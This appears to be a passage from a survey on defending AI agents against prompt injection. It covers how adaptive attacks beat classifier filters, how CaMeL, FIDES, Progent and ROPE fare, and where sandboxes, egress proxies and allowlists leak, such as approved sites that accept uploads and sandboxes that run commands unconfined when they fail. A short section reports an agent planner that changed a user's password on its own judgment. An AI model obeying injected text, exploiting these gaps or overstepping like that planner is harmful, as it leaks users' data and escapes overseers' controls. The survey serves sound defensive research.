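| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard barely reduced the agent's usefulness but stopped very few attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the stronger filters would keep even their modest advantage if tuned to an acceptable false positive rate.

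The adaptive rates count a case as a success if any of up to 800 attempts worked, so they don't measure the chance that a single hostile page will succeed. Still, the typical successful attack took a few dozen attempts, which an attacker could make in an afternoon. An outside attacker would not normally see the score from a commercial product's filter. Hiding the score does little to protect the three open classifiers, because anyone can download a copy and see its scores.

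Prompt-based defences did no better. Nasr and colleagues tested one that marks which text to trust and another that repeats the user's request after each untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but adaptive attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of the four models tested. On the fourth, GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 47% of the time against marking and 69% against repetition. These defences closely resemble the delimiters and hardened instructions that did best in INFUSE, so the 14.3% in that test probably reflects performance against attackers who don't adapt.

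People did even better than the automated attacker. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and participants beat all 40 challenges. On 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated attacker tried, at least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the automated attacker succeeded on 69%. The comparison is not quite fair, since hundreds of people could try each scenario and the automated attacker had one run. But the best single participant who tried all 29 also did better than the automated attacker, succeeding on 75%.

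When each submission in the contest is counted separately, 1% to 24% succeeded with PromptGuard in place, depending on the model. For five of the six models, the success rate was higher with the filter than without it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 23.8% with PromptGuard and 9.3% without. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. Contestants differed greatly in skill and effort, and nobody controlled who tried which challenge, so these rates reflect the contestants as much as the filter.

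Nasr and colleagues found that combining several detectors did not solve the problem either. They still recommend detectors as part of a broader defence, because detectors are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. None of the twelve defences was a probe-based filter, so these results do not establish how well probes would withstand attacks.

### Why fixed test sets flatter a filter

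A fixed test mostly measures how well a filter handles attacks that its developers could already have seen. Developers train classifiers on published attacks and often test them on other published attacks, which tend to be similar. Nasr and colleagues point out that the available collections are small, so a classifier can learn the peculiarities of the examples instead of what makes a text hostile. This is a bigger problem in security than in many other uses of machine learning because attackers can look for the cases that the training missed.

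Published attacks also go out of date, and a filter can then get credit for stopping attacks the model would have resisted anyway. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a filter, so any filter tested on that model with that attack would have had a perfect score. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 75% of cases both without a filter and with PromptGuard. Readers can tell whether a filter made a difference only if the test also reports the attack's success rate with the filter switched off.

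The choice of attack can affect test results more than the choice of defence. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four generic attack texts on GPT-4o. Three succeeded less than 6% of the time, and the fourth 58%. Researchers who used only the three weaker texts might have concluded that the model hardly needed a filter.

Fixed tests also tend to end when the task ends. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. Such tests would therefore miss an injection that enters an agent's notes and takes effect in a later task.

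Fixed tests are still useful. Many attackers probably copy texts that have worked elsewhere, and a fixed test gives a reasonable estimate of how well a filter handles those texts. It also lets a developer check that an update hasn't made the filter worse.

### Developers' results for their own agents

Companies that sell agents can test the whole product, including filters that outsiders never see. Anthropic began publishing test results for Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets its model operate a web browser, while the product was still new. When it released an improved version after the research preview, Anthropic compared four models without safeguards, with the original safeguards and with the improved ones. This is a good design because it separates the effect of the safeguards from that of the model.

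The attacker in that comparison tried and combined many techniques known to work. It was a "best-of-N" attacker, which makes many attempts and keeps the best, so the results are success rates after all of those attempts. The best result was an attack success rate of about 1%. PYMNTS reports in *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* that this is still a meaningful risk.

Later results appear in system cards, which developers publish with new models to report on testing and safety. VentureBeat reported that the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave separate rates by type of task, number of attempts and use of safeguards. The Decoder reported newer figures from the Opus 5 card, including results on a general injection test by the security firm Gray Swan.

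| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
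| Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

The rows for Opus 4.6 show why a single headline figure is uninformative. No attacks succeeded against the model in one setting, but most eventually did in another. There, the success rate without safeguards was more than four times as high after 200 attempts as after one. Safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts, but it was still above half. The two rates after 200 attempts equal 11/14 without safeguards and 8/14 with them, so the test may have covered only a few scenarios. If so, the safeguards may have changed the outcome in only three of them.

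The Gray Swan results are more reassuring, with the attack success rate after 15 attempts falling by almost two thirds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse, so the 0.2-point gap between them suggests that differences of roughly that size can be ignored. However, 15 attempts is few for a determined attacker, since the automated attacker in Nasr and colleagues' tests typically needed 13 even against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro.

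Opus 5 also had an attack success rate of zero in 129 browser scenarios, whether counted by attempt or by scenario. If the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will do, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). But attackers don't choose at random and will look for scenarios outside the sample. According to the Anthropic system card, Opus 5 improved over Opus 4.8 more in resistance to injection than in any other area of agent safety, with gains in coding, computer use and browsing.

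Anthropic has since released newer models, including Fable 5.2, which it announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Rates measured on one model may not hold for its successor or for another company's agent. In INFUSE, GPT-5 followed 26% of the injected instructions, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano followed 8% and the later GPT-5.4 followed 13%. GPT-5's greater ability made it better at carrying out tasks but not at recognizing attacks. It often treated the attacker's instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's task.

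The choice of model may matter more than the choice of filter. Attack success rates in INFUSE ranged from 8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 42% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This range excludes Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose 3% rate came from runs that ended early when they reached a spending limit. Adding a guard model lowered the rate on the hard subset by only 14 percentage points. However, Haiku's resistance came with a drop in task completion, from 75% without an attack to 53% under attack.

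### Whether layers and retraining change the picture

In response to results like those of Nasr and colleagues, developers say that nobody should rely on a single fixed filter. They update their classifiers as new attacks appear, train the model itself to ignore injected instructions, and put further controls behind both, so an attacker has to get past several defences that keep changing. PYMNTS describes this approach at Anthropic, which has improved its classifiers since the research preview and employs people to attack its products. Microsoft also combines hardened instructions and marked text with a classifier called Prompt Shields.

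Anthropic's falling rates support this reply, and the test of Claude for Chrome suggests that a well-maintained combination can do much better than the open classifiers did. But two classifiers trained on similar examples will often miss the same attacks, so adding the second may achieve little. A classifier on incoming text and a limit on where the agent can send data fail for different reasons, so getting past one doesn't help an attacker get past the other.

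Training a model to resist injections also works much less well against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. Meta SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama model trained this way. In INFUSE, the training reduced the attack success rate from 29.6% to 7.8% for the larger of the two versions tested. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the success rate against Meta SecAlign was 2% with fixed attacks and 96% with adaptive ones. They cite earlier research on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect against adaptive ones. Training gave the classifiers real protection only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model during training, and only against the types of attack they used.

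The large developers now say they are doing this kind of retraining, so the failure of older, fixed defences doesn't prove that the current ones will fail. The developers' own figures don't prove that the current defences will hold, since the results depend on how good the attackers in their tests are. Nasr and colleagues recommend having skilled people attack the system with full details of its defences. Gray Swan's outside benchmark comes closer to this than a company's internal test, but its published rates stop at 15 attempts.

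Even a developer that retrains quickly must first learn of the attack. How long this takes depends on whether anyone notices the first successful attacks. A filter produces no alert when it misses an attack, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the agent's logs or a user who notices missing money.

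## Controlled tests of designs that limit what an agent can do

Some researchers assume that hostile text will reach the model and that the model will sometimes obey it, so they restrict what the agent can do next instead of relying on recognising such text. Four designs of this kind, called CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and ROPE, stopped nearly all the attacks in their developers' tests. However, the restrictions leave some tasks unfinished, especially when an agent has to choose its next step from what it has just read, as agents on the open web often do.

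### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and decides what to do, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that adds data tracking to this split.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts work together. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it and the interpreter stores the answer in a variable. Hostile text can change the value of that variable but can't add a step to the program.

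The interpreter also tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, then allows or blocks the call.

Suppose the office manager asks an agent to email the printer budget to the company's accountant, whose address is in a file called contacts.txt. The privileged model might write this program, in which `ask_reader` passes a text to the quarantined model:

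```
notes   = read_file("contacts.txt")
address = ask_reader("Find the accountant's email address", notes)
budget  = read_file("budget.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

The interpreter tags the contents of contacts.txt with their source, and the address inherits that tag. The budget's tag lists its permitted readers, for example the manager, the finance team and the accountant. Before the last line runs, a policy checks whether the recipient is on that list. The accountant is on it, so the email is sent.

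Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in contacts.txt to give a different address, and the quarantined model obeys. The program's steps are still correct, so separating the models would not by itself prevent the leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) works through a similar case, in which an untagged design sends out private notes. The same paper proves that adding tags and a policy prevents the leak in that program, whatever the quarantined model does. In the budget example, CaMeL's policy would refuse the call because the attacker is not a permitted reader. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes such a policy, which blocks confidential documents from going to unauthorised addresses even if the quarantined model supplied those addresses.

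The policy can't verify that an address is the right one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models an email task in which injected text cannot alter the subject or body, but the recipient's address stays marked as untrusted because it came from an untrusted email. If the accountant in the example were new and not yet on the budget's list, the policy would block her real address too. The system could ask the manager to confirm it, but that would add another approval request. If the planted address belonged to someone in the finance team, the policy would allow the budget to be sent to the wrong colleague.

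### What CaMeL costs and where it leaks

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for several designs that enforce rules outside the model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to prevent succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. For a company whose agents do predictable work with sensitive data, the added security could justify the extra tokens and lower completion rate.

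Information can still leak when a program chooses between two messages based on a private fact, because the recipient can infer the fact even if neither message contains it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tags that track data but not the program's choices don't prevent such leaks in every plan. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two similar leaks in their own system.

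CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it, so an agent may do a lot of work before a policy blocks its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it starts. Their method can enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring a security team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program breaks a rule, the privileged model receives an explanation and tries to repair the program. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

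*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends combining CaMeL with a sandbox. A sandbox that permits email may let any message out, whereas CaMeL checks where a message's contents and address came from. The paper also warns that Python's flexibility makes programs hard to analyse, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

### FIDES and information-flow control

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a more flexible version from Microsoft called FIDES. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

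When software combines two pieces of data, the result carries the restrictions of both. If Ann, Ben and Carol may read one document and Ben, Carol and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary. FIDES then enforces two main rules. An agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it, and it may send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

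These rules quickly become severely restrictive for an ordinary agent. A model that has read one untrusted email might have been influenced by it, so everything the model does afterwards counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results in variables. The planning model sees a variable's name and can pass it to a tool, but doesn't see the contents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies this as the feature FIDES shares with CaMeL, since both keep untrusted data out of the planner's prompt. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES doesn't fix the whole plan at the start.

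Sometimes the planner must learn something before it can continue. If the user asks for a calendar entry whenever an email proposes a meeting, the planner needs to know whether an email proposes one. FIDES can have a quarantined model read the email and restrict its answer to yes or no. A single yes or no can't carry a new instruction, so a policy may accept it. A hostile email could still cause the model to answer wrongly and trigger an unwanted calendar entry.

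Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. When the rules were not enforced, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. When they were enforced, no attacks succeeded against either. The security result therefore comes from the rules, while hiding data in variables mainly lets the agent complete more tasks under them. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed without an attack.

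| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules enforced | FIDES, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average | 84% | 42% | 50% |

The paper emphasises the gain of 8 percentage points over an ordinary agent under the same rules. An organisation that now runs its agents without such rules would care more about the fall from 84% to 50%. Many of the failures were deliberate refusals. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it, which the rules forbid.

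Other failures occurred because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the share of travel tasks completed rose from 41% to 68%. Newer models would probably do even better. FIDES also adds model calls, which increase time and token use, but Costa and colleagues did not measure by how much.

FIDES had one advantage in the test that operators won't have. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An operator has to assign labels without knowing where the next attack will appear.

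### Progent and rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that limits the agent's tools instead of tracking its data. A policy lists which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Ordinary software checks each call against the policy and refuses any that it doesn't allow.

Few people would write a new policy for every request, so a language model writes one from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to follow the instructions in Alice's latest email. At first the policy permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read other emails and post the summary.

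A hostile email could also prompt the model to request permissions. Progent therefore passes every proposed change to a solver, a program that uses logic to determine whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one refused. The change needs approval if it would, and otherwise takes effect automatically. Only 6% of the changes on AgentDojo needed approval, though that share would probably be higher for work that is harder to plan.

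Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB. Agents completed about as many tasks as before on both. Shi and colleagues approved every policy change automatically to imitate a careless user. This made the test harder in one sense, because the approval step stopped nothing. The low rates therefore depended on GPT-4o writing sensible policies after reading hostile text. When a security-conscious person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded.

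Progent is easier to adopt than CaMeL or FIDES because it can run as a separate program between an existing agent and its tools. When it runs this way, it can't check built-in tools that the agent calls directly.

### ROPE and the origin of each value

The budget example showed that a policy may have to refuse a correct address because it came from an unacceptable source. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) try to reduce such refusals by using the user's request to determine which sources are acceptable.

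Before the agent starts, a model called the router reads the request and chooses a rule for each sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment. The router receives no web pages, emails or other outside text. A rule might require the argument's value to appear in the request itself, in a message from a sender the user named, or in the user's protected records, such as past transactions. For irreversible actions like deleting a code repository, the default is to refuse unless the request names the target.

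As the agent works, software labels what the agent reads according to evidence that can't be faked within the text, such as an email's authenticated sender. Before any action that changes something or sends data out, ROPE checks, without using a language model, that each value covered by an origin rule appears in full in an acceptable source.

If the manager had said that the accountant's address was in an email from Alice, ROPE could accept an address from Alice's authenticated message and reject one from a stranger claiming to be her. It would still reject an address that appeared only in contacts.txt. A file is a single block of text that several people may have edited, so naming it in the request does not make its contents trustworthy.

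Ma and colleagues prove that an origin rule rejects any value that appears only in text an attacker can write, provided the platform's labels are correct and the list of sensitive arguments is complete. Rewording an attack can't change whether a given value passes, but an attacker can still try to steer the agent towards the wrong value from an acceptable source.

The tests of ROPE covered three AgentDojo environments and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks and 560 attack cases. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent on AgentDyn, ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack, from 46.7% to 36.7%. With Progent, the agent completed 6.7%. With ROPE's fixed default rules and no router, it completed 25%, so adapting the rules to each request recovered about half of the tasks lost under the default rules.

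ROPE makes only one extra model call per task, but its results depend on which model it uses as the router. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.8, which is far more capable than the agent it was protecting. With three cheaper routers, attack success rates were between 1.6% and 5.8%. Forbidding the router to loosen any default rule cut the rate to zero for every router, but the agents with cheaper routers then completed only 15% to 18% of tasks.

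ROPE can block useful work that depends on untrusted text. Its developers found that 215 of 411 runs without an attack failed across all models and both benchmarks. ROPE had refused a call in 96 of the failed runs, and in 83 of those, the necessary value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill. The account number appeared only on the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment.

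### Tasks that an agent cannot plan in advance

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built the *AgentDyn* benchmark because they thought AgentDojo made restrictive designs look too practical. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, whereas every AgentDyn task does. Each AgentDyn task also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first, so a defence can't succeed by ignoring all outside instructions.

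The table gives their results for agents running on GPT-4o. PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers that Nasr and colleagues also attacked. DRIFT, another restrictive design, makes a plan from the request and uses a model to judge departures from the plan.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0% | 27.2% |
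| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

CaMeL's perfect security score has no practical value here because the agent completed no tasks. Progent had many more tools to manage than on AgentDojo, and its errors in assigning permissions accumulated until it blocked almost every useful action. Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25% of tasks. Filters can also block useful work, as PIGuard did when it mistook helpful instructions for attacks, which happened often.

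Li and colleagues chose tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, so CaMeL's score of zero doesn't measure how common such tasks are in real use. They also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, although in practice a person could help the agent complete some of the blocked tasks. Still, the benchmark resembles web browsing more closely than AgentDojo does. A CaMeL program could collect three printer prices if the manager supplied the pages. But if one supplier had moved its prices behind an unexpected link, the program would have no step for following it.

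Xiang and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents need plans and policies that can change. Even a harmless error, such as a missing software component, can make a fixed plan fail. Nobody can write a complete policy in advance for an agent that is debugging a program, because nobody can predict which files it will have to read, edit or run. They propose a system in which one part drafts the plan and policy, another reviews every change, and a third enforces the current policy on each action.

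Progent uses a model to update the agent's policy, which makes the agent more useful but gives outside text a way to influence its permissions. Xiang and colleagues criticise Progent for passing unrestricted text from the environment to this model, and would allow only structured input. They present their proposal as a research direction and do not test a complete system, so it is not yet known how much work such an agent could finish.

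### Attackers who know the design

Most of these results come from fixed attacks. Many filters also looked strong against fixed attacks until Nasr and colleagues tested them with adaptive ones. Narisetty and colleagues therefore wrote an attack aimed at Progent's weakest point, the model that updates its policy. They ran the attack three times on part of AgentDojo, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to act as the agent and to write policies.

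| | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the fixed one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the wording meant to fool the policy model made the instruction less persuasive to the agent. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because they used one handwritten attack and eight user tasks from each of three environments, and in one environment no attack worked even without a defence. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company building security tools on the same principle.

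Ma and colleagues ran a stronger test, in which an automated attacker revised each attack over six rounds. On AgentDyn, Progent's attack success rate rose above 12% for two of the three agent models tested. DRIFT's rose from 7.1% to 28.5% on the largest open model, and ROPE's barely changed. These results fit the designs, because Progent and DRIFT let a model read outside text while deciding what to permit, and ROPE doesn't.

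ROPE's developers ran the comparison themselves, which is an obvious weakness. Three of them had also helped build AgentDyn, and some had worked on the automated attacker. The test ran for only six rounds, far fewer than the 800 attempts that Nasr and colleagues allowed. More attempts should not get an attacker's address past a correctly set origin rule, since ROPE's proof covers every wording. But they might let an attacker find an argument without such a rule, or a harmful action that uses only accepted values. CaMeL was left out of the adaptive test because it completed no AgentDyn tasks even without an attack.

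### False answers that break no rule

All four designs check actions, so they do little about hostile text that only changes an answer. If a supplier's page gives a false price, the printer agent can record it without making a forbidden call. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. FIDES would still deliver that summary to the right person.

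The developers count such cases differently, which makes their headline rates hard to compare. Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks that persuade an agent to choose a particular hotel, reasoning that someone who controls the hotel's information could just change it. Costa and colleagues reviewed the successful attacks by hand and did not count those that altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. Ma and colleagues counted such attacks, and 23 of the 51 fixed attacks that succeeded against ROPE only got the agent to recommend a hotel in its reply.

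Another 21 of those attacks put harmful content into a message that the agent was allowed to send. In one case, the user asked the agent to send Alice a summary of an article, and the agent also sent her a phishing link from the article. Alice was an approved recipient, and ROPE had no rule for the message text because a summary can contain almost anything. A content filter on outgoing messages might catch a known phishing address, so filters are still useful alongside these designs.

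### Mistakes in labels and policies

Enforcement software applies its rules even when they are wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make errors when they write them by hand. Having a model write the policies saves labour, but hostile text in a tool result may lead the model to relax a restriction. The solver detects when a change adds permissions, but it can't determine whether the task needs them.

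Labels can also be wrong. These designs generally trust whatever the user types, including text pasted from a hostile page. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that the deployable version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Treating it as untrusted would be safer, but every forgotten label would then block some legitimate work.

ROPE needs a complete list of the tools and arguments that can cause harm. This matters particularly on the web, where a tool for reading pages can also send data in its requests. ROPE doesn't check read-only calls, so an operator who classified such a tool as read-only would leave a gap the proof doesn't cover.

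### A planner that oversteps by itself

A planner that never sees hostile text can still act against its user's wishes. In the printer task, it might open a supplier account in the company's name. A policy that checks only where values came from could allow this, because the decision would follow from the manager's own request and the company's details would come from trusted records.

Costa and colleagues observed a milder case. A user asked the agent to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, so the planner saw little more than amounts and dates. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. This broke no rule, and the benchmark counted the task as completed.

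Limits on the actions themselves offer more protection. ROPE's default would stop an agent from deleting a repository that the user hadn't mentioned, whatever its reason for trying. Progent lets an organisation set rules that no task-specific policy can override, so a company could forbid its agents to open accounts. The tests of FIDES, Progent and ROPE measured successful attacks and completed tasks, so they don't show how often such rules would prevent an agent from overstepping when nobody is attacking it.

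## Access limits and permission prompts in products now in use

Commercial agents mostly rely on simpler limits than CaMeL or ROPE. Their commands run in a sandbox, software outside the sandbox decides which websites they can reach, and a person or a second model approves riskier actions. Most of the evidence on these controls is the developers' own documentation and usage data. Documentation is good evidence of what a product permits by default, but not of how often its limits prevent harm. The usage data suggest that people who must approve every action soon stop reading the requests.

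### A sandbox with one way out

Egress control begins by removing the sandbox's ordinary network connection. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that sandboxed commands in Claude Code can reach the internet only through a socket, a local connection to a proxy program running outside the sandbox. The proxy forwards requests to websites.

Suppose the printer agent writes a script to download a supplier's price list. The script has no direct route to the supplier, so its request goes to the proxy, which checks the site's name against an allowlist. If the supplier is listed, the proxy forwards the request and passes back the reply. If not, the proxy doesn't forward the request, and Claude Code asks the manager whether to permit the site. According to Anthropic, the operating system applies the same restriction to every program that a command starts, so the agent can't get round it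 by having one script launch another.

A sandbox has to limit files as well as traffic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Code* explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any private keys it finds on the disk, while one with unrestricted file access could break out of the sandbox and regain network access. Codex also keeps certain folders read-only even inside the project it is working on, including one that holds its own settings.

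The proxy is useful only if the sandbox has no other exit, and misconfigured test sandboxes have had one. Even a sound sandbox may contain only part of the agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts commands, but Anthropic warns that the agent's file tools and its MCP servers, which are add-on programs that connect it to other services, still run directly on the user's computer. To confine those too, customers must run all of Claude Code inside an isolated environment. According to Claude Almanac, an unofficial guide, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands anyway. An administrator can make the commands fail instead, which seems better for any company that relies on the sandbox.

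Codex has a similar trap because it controls network access with two settings. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes one that gives commands network access and another that applies a list of allowed and forbidden sites. A user who turns on only the first gives the agent unrestricted access. With both on, an empty list blocks all sites, and a rule that forbids a site overrides any rule that allows it. The proxy also checks whether a site's name resolves to an address on the user's private network. OpenAI calls this check "best-effort" and advises customers who expect DNS attacks to add a control at a lower level of the network.

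### Credentials the agent never holds

Many tasks require a password or access token. Developers can keep these from the agent by having software outside the sandbox add them to approved requests.

Claude Code's cloud version limits what an agent can do with Git, the system programmers use to store and share code. *Claude Code sandboxing*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's announcement, describes a proxy that handles requests requiring a login. Before contacting GitHub, the proxy checks which branch, or line of work, the agent is trying to change. A hijacked agent could still put bad code on the permitted branch, but it couldn't steal a credential that works elsewhere.

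OpenAI's Codex runs cloud tasks in two phases. The setup phase has internet access and can use stored secrets to install the software the project needs. The system then removes the secrets and, by default, turns off internet access before the agent begins. This approach is simple and strong, and it suits work whose requirements are known beforehand. If the agent later needs another package, it can't download it unless the customer has allowed some internet access.

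### Default settings

The table compares the defaults described in documentation and announcements from 2026. Unlike the other entries, Microsoft's covers controls that a company can apply to many agents, including those from other developers.

| Product | Internet access at the start | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | None for commands; web search uses stored results | User approves network access and edits outside the project |
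| Codex in the cloud | None after setup | Customer can permit chosen sites and read-only requests |
| ChatGPT's browsing tools | Open web | Unverified links need the user's approval or the agent must try another route |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | The computer's own connection, or approved sites only if the user turns on the sandbox | A classifier reviews riskier actions on most paid plans |
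| Claude Code in the cloud | Approved sites only | Git credentials stay outside the sandbox |
| Microsoft's agent controls (partly in preview) | Each company decides | Company can remove write access, require approval or stop the agent |

Coding agents can start offline because most of their work is in files. OpenAI further limits Codex's exposure by answering its web searches from an index OpenAI maintains, so the agent reads stored copies instead of live pages. This keeps out text an attacker has just published, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. Giving Codex full access removes several protections at once, including this one, because search switches to live results.

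A browsing agent has to visit live sites, so its developers limit what it can do there. In December 2025, Google described software for its Chrome agent that sorts origins (roughly, individual websites) for each task into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. In the printer task, the agent could be allowed to read the suppliers' sites and edit an online spreadsheet, but it would have no access to the manager's webmail. When Anthropic began testing its Chrome extension in August 2025, it left more to users, who granted access site by site and confirmed actions such as purchases.

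### Read-only requests and logged-out browsing

Customers who turn on internet access for Codex in the cloud can restrict it to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which by convention fetch information without changing anything. An agent restricted this way can read a supplier's prices but should be unable to place an order or post a comment. The restriction doesn't stop leaks, since even a GET request can carry data out. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* recommends permitting only the sites and request types that a task needs.

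Software can enforce such a rule only on traffic it can read. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), a commentator's guide, describes a read-only mode that turns off SOCKS5, a general method of relaying traffic. The proxy cannot inspect the contents of an encrypted SOCKS5 connection, so it cannot distinguish a harmless download from an upload.

Logged-out browsing removes access to the user's accounts rather than restricting the type of request, so the agent can't read the manager's email or order with a stored payment card. OpenAI offered this mode when it launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. Logged-out browsing would be enough for two of the three printer suppliers, but the third shows prices only to registered customers. The manager would have to look up that price or let the agent log in to that one account, which would be much safer than giving it a browser signed in to all the manager's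 accounts.

### Hostile text on approved sites

An allowlist controls which sites an agent can contact, but not what those sites send back. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for testing agents that may visit only approved sites. The researchers built it because existing tests put hostile text on pages that such an agent could never open, whereas real attackers can put it in comments and wiki pages on approved sites. The paper establishes that this route exists but reports no attack success rates.

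Customers who don't want to write an allowlist for OpenAI's Codex can choose a ready-made one with about 70 domains that programmers commonly need. The list includes github.com, so it would let the agent read the GitHub bug report that OpenAI's documentation uses to illustrate prompt injection. Hidden instructions in that report make the agent send project data to an outside site.

The list of approved sites would still stop this leak, because the receiving site isn't on it. Egress control can therefore prevent a leak even when it has let the attack in. But several sites on the list accept uploads from anyone with an account, so an approved site could both supply the hostile text and receive the data. Allowing only read-only requests would make this harder. Anthropic warns that any setup that allows outgoing traffic can leak whatever the agent can read.

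Lists of approved domains also need maintenance, since a domain can expire and pass to a new owner. Some companies instead permit everything except known bad sites. Microsoft offers this for agents through address filters and threat intelligence, along with restrictions on file uploads and downloads. This approach suits an agent that has to browse widely, though any list of bad sites has gaps.

### Checking the exact link

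OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check on a link's full address for ChatGPT. OpenAI decided against a list of trusted sites because a trusted site can forward a visitor to another site, so checking only the first site's name may miss the real destination. A strict list would also produce constant warnings, because people visit far more sites than any list contains.

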